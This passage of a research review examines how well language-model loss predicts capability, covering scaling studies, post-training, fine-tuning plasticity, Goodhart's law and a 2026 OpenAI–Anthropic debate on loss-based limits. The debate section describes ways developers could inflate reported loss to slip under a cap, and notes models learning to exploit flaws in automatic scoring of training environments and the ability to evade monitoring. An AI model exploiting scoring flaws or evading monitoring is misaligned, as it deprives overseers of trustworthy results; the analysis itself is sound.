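| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 54.7% | 4.9% |
| Comment threads | 225 | 79.8% | 14.7% |
| Public language datasets | 226 | 69.9% | 30.2% |
| News | 235 | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| Encyclopedias | 549 | 53.8% | 0.7% |

The models with the second- and third-lowest perplexity almost failed both tasks, while two with much higher perplexity did fairly well. Lower perplexity also went with worse performance in two models trained on mixtures of sources. The one trained on community sites and news had a perplexity of 154 and answered 9% of the questions about passages, while the one trained on the question-and-answer site and encyclopedias had a perplexity of 165 and answered 42%.

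Perplexity was still somewhat related to performance. In the table, the rank correlation between low perplexity and high scores is about 0.6 for the questions and 0.7 for the reviews, although seven models are too few to conclude much. Within a single training run, perplexity and accuracy improved together. The differences between sources were largest when the models had to learn from examples in the prompt, and when Shin and colleagues gave no examples, they found a somewhat closer link between perplexity and performance. It seems that the source of the text affects how well a model learns from examples, and that average perplexity largely doesn't reflect this.

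*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that models with the same loss can differ in downstream performance even when trained on identical data. The models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. For some experiments, the researchers generated text from an artificial grammar, so they knew the lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to recover a hidden feature of the grammar.

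| Model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 49.2% |
| Trained with an extra objective meant to harm later use | 3.206 | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. Larger models were also up to 6.9 points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm. Once the loss is near its minimum, the algorithm tends to move towards parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the loss, and models with such settings did better in their experiments.

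But models at the lowest possible loss all assign the same probabilities as one another for each hidden word, so anyone who uses only those probabilities will see no difference between the models. The differences appear when someone trains a classifier on the models' internals. The result therefore shows that loss can mislead developers who plan further training, but it is little evidence about base models that simply answer a prompt. Liu and colleagues also used text simple enough for models to reach the minimum loss, which they considered impractical with real large-scale data.

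A similar caution applies to *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026), which studies models trained to fill in hidden parts of strings that represent a molecule's atoms and bonds. Sagawa and Kojima tested how well the models predicted molecular properties on 36 tasks, either by fine-tuning them or by training a simple predictor on their internals. Larger models, more data and longer training all lowered the loss, even on the molecules used in the tests.

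Larger models usually did better on the tasks, but training on more than 2.7 billion tokens helped little and sometimes hurt. Sagawa and Kojima also followed one small model through four passes over the data. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the simple predictor tended to do worse as the loss fell, and average results peaked before the end of the first pass.

Loss may be an unusually poor guide to what a chemistry model can do. A molecule's string doesn't state whether the molecule is toxic, so a model can get very good at predicting strings without learning anything about toxicity. Web text, however, contains many questions along with their answers, and a model that predicts it well has to learn some of those answers.

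### One task at a time

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) fitted a law that relates loss to the average score over many tasks, and left the prediction of individual tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined each of that study's 46 tasks separately. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

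Lower loss may still indicate a better model on the other 61% of tasks. Lourie and colleagues called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose scores stay flat and then shoot up fails this test, even though the models with the lowest loss do best on it. The 39% measures how often someone could extend a simple trend from weak models to strong ones. The model with the lower loss could be better much more often than that.

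The classification also depends on the experiment. Other researchers tested ten of the tasks in a second set of experiments, and three behaved differently. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one set and improved cleanly in the other. The two sets differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set because the models' losses were too close together.

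### Forecasting a score in two steps

Developers would like to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. A common approach goes through task loss. The developer first trains a series of small models and fits a curve that predicts task loss from training compute $C$:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

She then fits a second curve, often S-shaped, that turns this loss into accuracy:

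$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $b + a$ is the highest score the curve can reach, and $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them. She forecasts a larger model's accuracy by putting its compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

The first step is usually easier, because task loss can fall smoothly even when accuracy doesn't change. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, yet their task loss followed the fitted curve. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) also found that task loss was more stable than accuracy on single tasks. But the curve holds only for the training recipe it was fitted to, so a developer who changes the training data for the large model may have to fit it again.

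Some forecasts of task performance use a model's average loss on general text instead of its loss on the task. This assumes that the average contains all the information needed to predict performance on every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops this assumption and trains a small network to predict a model's task accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores.

The second step can fail in more ways. On a multiple-choice question, accuracy depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest on text that isn't among the options. After more training, the correct answer has 4% and the wrong one 5%. The task loss has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, but the model now picks the wrong answer.

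In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. When the score was the log-probability of the right answer, about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge had a correlation above 0.75. When they instead divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40% did. Accuracy followed compute even less closely. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, which can't be done from the loss on correct answers alone.

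Test scores can also hide improvement when a model must get every step of a problem right. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 70% to 80%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 0.08% to 1.2%, a change that would be barely detectable on a test of a few hundred problems. At 90% per step, its chance of solving the problem is 12%. If all the small models score close to zero, their scores cannot show when larger models will start to do better.

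All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every threshold. Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. Scores still improved only once loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation may account for part of this. Another possibility is that models really do learn little about hard exam questions until they have learned much else.

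van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to see some of the hidden progress by giving models part of a worked solution. In one version they put the solution in the prompt and hid a random share of its words. Without hints, models in a series called Delphi scored close to zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about $10^{22}$ operations. With half of the words visible, even models with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both compute and the amount of help, so the researchers could fit one formula to both and then set the help to zero.

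Their best forecast for Delphi used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each choice of token. They predicted the score of a model to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%, using only models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, a thousandth of its compute. An ordinary curve of accuracy against compute missed by 13 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks they tested, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

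Errors can add up even when each step works fairly well. Suppose accuracy on a task runs from 25% to 100% and the S-curve has a steepness $k$ of 8. Near the middle of the curve, an error of only 0.05 nats in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 7 points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared two-step forecasts with curves fitted directly to accuracy and compute. The direct curves predicted the accuracy of larger models better, which the paper attributes to compounding errors in the two-step forecasts.

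Two-step forecasts can still be accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted separate curves to 17 tasks, converted each predicted loss to accuracy, and combined the results into a forecast for a broader set of 22 tasks. The forecast was 0.3837 and the observed score was 0.3865. Each task had its own threshold and slope, which a single curve for the average loss would have hidden, and errors on individual tasks could cancel in the average.

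### Task loss on small models

Some of the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues found in single tasks may come from using accuracy as the measure, since small models get few answers right and their scores fluctuate. Min (2026) examined this in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, a study of how to train on a limited amount of text by repeating it. Min trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters at different batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes before each update). Loss on general text was lowest at about 64 sequences per batch for all three model sizes.

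Min then checked this choice on eight benchmarks. Accuracy varied a lot from one saved model to the next, while task loss, in bits per byte, generally gave smoother curves. Where a curve had the clear U shape expected around a best batch size, its lowest point was again near 64. On this evidence, noise in the scores was part of the reason they had seemed to disagree with the loss.

However, the disagreement was consistent in another experiment, where Min tried DiLoCo. This method trains several copies of a model separately and periodically combines their changes. The table compares DiLoCo with ordinary training in batches of 512 sequences, after the same number of updates. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a scene.

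| | Ordinary training | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | 3.091 | 3.128 |
| HellaSwag, bits per byte | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Eight tasks, bits per byte | 1.308 | 1.344 |
| Eight tasks, accuracy | 45.7% | 47.0% |

DiLoCo did worse on every measure of loss but better on both measures of accuracy. In a shorter run, it had done better on task loss and accuracy, but not on general-text loss. Min calls this one of the few settings where loss and task results consistently led to different conclusions, and regards the method as promising but unproven. The exception is useful because the models were trained on the same text. A smooth measure makes trends easier to see, but it can still give a better score to the model that answers fewer questions correctly.

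### When loss and scores agree

Recent work mostly treats loss as a good guide to what a model can do when the training data is fixed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their perplexity is equal, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. This assumption, based largely on results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, lets them compare model designs by loss alone.

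This is compatible with the 2025 study, also by Lourie and colleagues, that found only 39% of tasks predictable. Two models with a loss of 2.5 may have the same abilities even if nobody can predict what a model with a loss of 2.0 will be able to do. For example, models with equal loss scored alike on both sides of the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, but scores at losses above 2.2 nats did not indicate that performance would improve below it. Loss can therefore be good enough for choosing between two designs without predicting what the chosen design will do at a larger scale.

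Averaging over tasks helps because it reduces random error. On a test of 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 40% will typically score about 2 points too high or too low by chance. The average of five such tests is typically off by about 1 point. Small improvements in loss often change accuracy by no more than this, so a single test can easily rank similar models in the wrong order.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text, at several model sizes. Average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve when plotted against loss, whichever method produced the model. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight models on five benchmarks. The seven trained on altered text had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the baseline,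 but the ranking by loss did not exactly match the ranking by accuracy. The paper uses loss as its main measure because individual benchmarks were too noisy to separate the methods.

Averaging scores across tasks doesn't correct for differences in training data. The Korean model trained on community sites did badly on several tasks, so an average would have shown the same failure. Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation despite differences in data, probably because their models ranged from weak to strong and most had learned from broad collections of text. Among models of similar strength, the same scatter around the trend line would give a weaker correlation.

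Changing the text used to measure loss can change which dataset looks better. In a 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. They tested the models on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. When loss was measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models, so RedPajama seemed better for learning the task. When loss was measured on code, C4 seemed better, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same. A likely reason is that RedPajama's code lowered its models' loss on code without helping them much with conversation.

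## Does loss still track quality after post-training?

Post-training can make a model far more capable while the loss its developer reports stays the same, because that figure normally describes the base model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, have almost equal base losses, but o3 scores much higher on capability tests. A lower base loss still helps, and it probably accounts for a large part of recent progress. But base loss is a poor way to compare models with very different post-training, and in some experiments the base model with the lowest loss was not the best to fine-tune.

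### Getting better without predicting better

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, which a program or another model scores, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This process doesn't reward the model for predicting what people would have written.

Suppose a base model answers a certain kind of mathematics question straight away 90% of the time and gets 20% of those answers right. The other 10% of the time, it writes out its working first and gets 90% right. Overall, it is right 27% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the share of answers with working to 95%, the model is right 86.5% of the time, even though neither way of answering has become more accurate. But its predictions of human text may get worse. If people show their working only 10% of the time, the model's loss on human replies rises by about 2.4 nats each.

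Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model, such as the tools it can call, lets the model apply it. Two models with equally good pretraining can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, Pachocki published the base-model losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. In the same article, he proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

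Pachocki mainly argues that the many methods used to build AI products mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. The published figures give this some support. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, but developers can always measure loss on new text.

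However, people have linked particular losses to particular abilities in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 is a better test because he made it in advance, although "transformative" can be interpreted in many ways.

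Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. To illustrate this, Kaplan set the losses of several models beside their scores on an index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures:

| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
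|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same results. According to web notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

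At the same loss, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 nats lower than o3's, but its score is 12 points lower. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, as *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, points out.

In the same table, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, as we would expect if loss tracks quality. Both are chat models that reply without a long stretch of reasoning first. The gain is about 3.6 points for each 0.01-nat reduction in loss. At this rate, a model with GPT-4o's kind of post-training would need a base loss of about 0.84 to match o3. One pair of models is a very weak basis for this rate, but the estimate gives an idea of how much pretraining progress the reinforcement learning in o3 may have been worth.

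Kaplan picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so we can't infer from them how common it is. Across the four OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and score is close to zero, but three of them have practically the same loss, so differences in loss can't account for much of the variation in score. Since GPT-3.5, both loss and capability have improved a great deal.

The capability score is also an imperfect measure of how useful a model is to its users. The o1 and o3 models write out long reasoning before they answer, which takes time and money. A user with a difficult proof to check may benefit fully from o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o, but one who wants a one-line reply may benefit little.

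The Claude figures are useful because they come from another developer. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so we can compare the slopes of their curves but can't compare the losses directly. Three Sonnet models have almost equal losses, but their scores differ by 10 points.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Pairs of models show that post-training matters, but not how much of overall progress it accounts for. In late November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for models whose developers publish the parameters, so that anyone can measure the loss of the base model. The sample was 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released over 18 months from January 2025. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to their scores on Epoch's public index:

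$$\text{score} = a + bL + ct$$

Here $L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenisers, and $t$ is the finished model's release date. The constant $c$ is the improvement per year among models with equal loss, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as progress overall.

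The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores with only two variables. But one of them, release date, stands in for everything other than loss that changed over time. Better reinforcement learning is probably the largest part of that, and longer reasoning and better fine-tuning data may also contribute. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. The share of improvement that comes from lower loss may also vary widely. Mowshowitz notes that base loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the finished models improved enormously.

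Ivanov's data also help answer an objection to OpenAI's chart. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so a loss measured on code might exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text newer than the models' training data. The main result was nearly the same for all three.

### A faster fall in loss, but no jump in scores

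METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses on OpenAI's curve (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work.

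Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026, although capability scores should have sped up then if loss tracked capability closely. Epoch's index did speed up earlier, in the middle of the long period when OpenAI's base loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

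Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those spent reasoning before an answer. Both indices let models use tokens flexibly, so a model can score highly either because each step is good or because it uses many steps well. The balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which has had less review than its reports.

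One could test the hypothesis by giving every model the same low limit on output tokens. If it is right, scores should then follow base loss more closely. That result would mean the recent fall in loss reflects a real improvement that current indices partly miss. Users might notice it as equally good answers that arrive sooner and cost less.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the loss dropped suddenly when OpenAI fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. gw cites a public remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. Catching up would explain why the loss fell so quickly and would be a reason not to expect the steep decline to continue,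 but it would not explain why the scores showed no break.

Some of the pattern might also come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the newer tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be equivalent to about 0.958 per token with the new tokeniser, so an improvement of 0.054 nats by GPT-4o would appear as only 0.006 on an uncorrected chart. GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 all use the newer tokeniser, so this would not affect Kaplan's comparisons among them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubtful.

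According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is a quirk of OpenAI's dataset. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### Getting round a limit on loss

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer can change its loss figure without changing what the model can do. Under a limit on loss, developers would have a reason to make their results look worse, which is much easier than making them look better, as people are tempted to do with most measures. According to oaoage, the possible methods include changing the training setup and the evaluation format. 凤凰网科技 adds that Kaplan thinks such changes would cost almost nothing.

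Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler example is a model trained to give 5% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in real text. Every other probability would shrink by 5%, so the loss would rise by $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.051$ nats per token. At the rate METR measured for 2022 to 2025, this would cancel more than two years of progress. But a program could forbid the extra token during generation and rescale the other probabilities, and the output would be exactly as good as before.

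An auditor with access to the model would find that trick quickly. It would be harder to prove that a developer had left a certain kind of code out of the training data so that the model would do badly on the test text, because developers have many legitimate reasons to change their data.

The third drawback is that if a limit restricted only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring, and a model can learn to exploit a mistake in the scoring instead of doing the task. Kaplan reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, but calls it preliminary and circumstantial. Lorica adds that Anthropic also worries that developers could spend a pause looking for better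 training methods and then make rapid progress when it ended.

These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan wants developers to track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Going by Ivanov's estimate, a limit on loss alone would cut the speed of progress by about half if models kept improving at a fixed loss at the same rate as before. The actual reduction could be smaller, because the limit would push more money and talent into post-training.

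### Better replies with a higher loss

So far this report has discussed the base model's loss on general text. Developers can also track loss during fine-tuning, on example replies held out of the training set. Two well-known early experiments found that this loss was not a better guide to usefulness, even though the replies are the kind of text the model should learn to write.

In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, many with replies written by hired labelers. The loss on held-out replies was lowest after one pass through the examples, when a developer would normally stop training, and then rose. But human ratings of the model's answers kept improving with further passes, as did the scores from a model trained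 to predict those ratings. The researchers trained for 16 passes and used the predicted ratings, not the loss, to choose the final version.

Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with reinforcement learning, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was much better at predicting text. A similar but less dramatic reversal occurred later between GPT-4.5 and o3.

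In 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported a similar result in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. As training went on, the quality of the model's replies improved even though its perplexity rose on held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The researchers first noticed this pattern themselves, then had ChatGPT rate the replies. They ended up choosing between saved versions of the model by hand, using 50 test prompts.

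A likely reason is overconfidence, as with the yes-or-no model that was almost certain of every answer. When a model is trained on the same few examples many times, it puts more and more probability on its preferred wording. This raises the loss on held-out replies that use different words, but a reader sees only the reply the model produces. Both experiments used many passes over small datasets, so one pass over a large dataset may not produce the same effect. Both also concern when to stop fine-tuning, so they aren't evidence against using base loss to compare base models.

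### Base models that are harder to improve

Two more recent studies held the fine-tuning fixed and tested whether the base model with the lowest loss gave the best result. The results matter because developers often choose a base model before adapting it, and sometimes a different team does the adapting.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues studied very long pretraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). In one test, they gave the same instruction tuning to two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. One version had been pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The longer-trained version was the better base model, but after tuning it did more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

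"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" argues that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of small models. More pretraining improved performance even with the noise, up to a point, after which the damage from the noise grew faster than the benefits of the extra training. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so a sensitive model can lose more of what it had learned. OLMo-1B was trained on over 2,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. A developer training a much larger model for a moderate time would have less reason to worry, although many small models for everyday use are trained for very long.

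Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar conflict in a routine setting. Weight decay is a technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If $\theta$ is a parameter, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the extra change is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

Many developers set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained models that differed only in $\lambda$, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They compared the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning with the $\lambda$ that gave the best average results afterward.

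| Model design | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Best $\lambda$ for base loss | Best $\lambda$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 | 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 | 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the $\lambda$ with the lowest base loss was not the best one for the fine-tuned model. The best setting in each of these groups was a stronger decay that made the base model slightly or somewhat worse at predicting text. Values above 0.1 also did better on five tests of language understanding and common sense and on a safety task, and the benefit remained when other training settings changed.

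Han and colleagues call a model's ability to learn from further training its plasticity. They found that stronger decay reduced overfitting and made categories easier for a simple classifier to separate using the model's internal representations. This fits what Liu and colleagues found earlier, that models with the same loss can differ in what a classifier can recover from their internal representations. Loss depends on the model's current parameters, but the result of fine-tuning also depends on how the model's behaviour changes as those parameters change.

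Base loss was still useful in these experiments. Stronger decay helped only among models with reasonable losses, and an extreme value of 10 could make the base model much worse. The search covered few values, so in some groups the two best settings may have been closer together than the table suggests. The largest group, at 4 billion parameters, showed no conflict between them. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether stronger decay would help as much before large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer might reasonably use loss to discard the clearly bad candidates, then fine-tune the few that remain.

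### Choosing a model for reinforcement learning

In a large 2025 study, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, loss was better than benchmark scores at predicting which fine-tuned models would benefit most from reinforcement learning. Developers of reasoning models usually fine-tune on worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning is expensive, so they want to pick the most promising fine-tuned model in advance, and the obvious choice is the one with the highest benchmark score.

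The researchers trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. High scores after fine-tuning often did not lead to high scores after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on simple or very similar examples could raise a model's score without improving its final result, and in some cases the final result was worse than applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Loss on held-out worked solutions predicted the final result much better, as did the share of problems that a model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The rank correlation between these measures and the final result was up to 0.5 higher than for the score after fine-tuning.

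It makes sense that loss would help here. Common reinforcement learning methods have a model attempt each problem several times, then favour the successful attempts over the failed ones. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. Suppose model X solves every problem 30% of the time, and model Y solves half of the problems 70% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time.

| | Model X | Model Y |
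|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 30% | 35% |
| Problems with at least one success in 16 attempts | 99.7% | about 51% |
| Average loss on producing a correct answer | 1.2 nats | 3.6 nats |

Y has the better benchmark score, but X has far more to learn from, and loss correctly ranks X higher. The model that solves a wider range of problems won't always have the lower loss, though. In the earlier example of a programmer who could make a hundred attempts, the model with the higher average loss was the better choice. A developer who can run the extra attempts has good reason to check both measures.

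This result is compatible with those of InstructGPT and LIMA, because the same rise in held-out loss can be harmless in a finished chatbot and a bad sign in a model that still has training ahead of it. Overconfidence in wording doesn't matter to a person who reads one reply, but it may do a lot of harm just before reinforcement learning, because it makes the model's attempts more alike and leaves fewer chances to find a better solution. Kang and colleagues tested this only in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and the loss that proved useful was measured on worked solutions to similar problems, not on general text.

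## What changes when models are selected for low loss?

Picking the model with the lowest loss selects partly for quality and partly for anything else that lowers loss, so the winner is usually worse than its loss suggests. The winner among ten models is probably still better than a random pick. When the search covers thousands of candidates, searching harder can give a worse result than searching less, but only if loss makes certain kinds of errors as a measure of quality.

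### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together.

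In regressional Goodhart, the simplest form of Goodhart's law, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. When models are selected for low loss, part of the best-scoring model's lead may come from predicting page footers and licence notices unusually well.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches values at which the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Among ordinary models, a lower loss on some text means better prediction. But even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, so an extremely low loss more likely means that the model saw the text in training.

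Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. Temperature scaling does this for users who read only a model's top answer. In the earlier yes-or-no example, it cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.33 nats without changing any answers.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. If buyers chose models by their loss on a public text, a seller could train on that text to lower the loss. If a rule instead prohibited models with loss below some limit, sellers would have a reason to make the loss look higher.

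### Picking the best of n

A short derivation shows how much regressional Goodhart costs. Suppose that the quality $G$ of the candidate models follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each model gets a score

$$M = G + \xi$$

where the error $\xi$ is also normal, is independent of quality and has standard deviation $\varepsilon$. For loss, the score would be the loss with its sign reversed and its scale adjusted. A program can measure loss almost exactly, so the error here is mostly everything that makes loss differ from quality, not a mistake in measurement. The correlation between score and quality is

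$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

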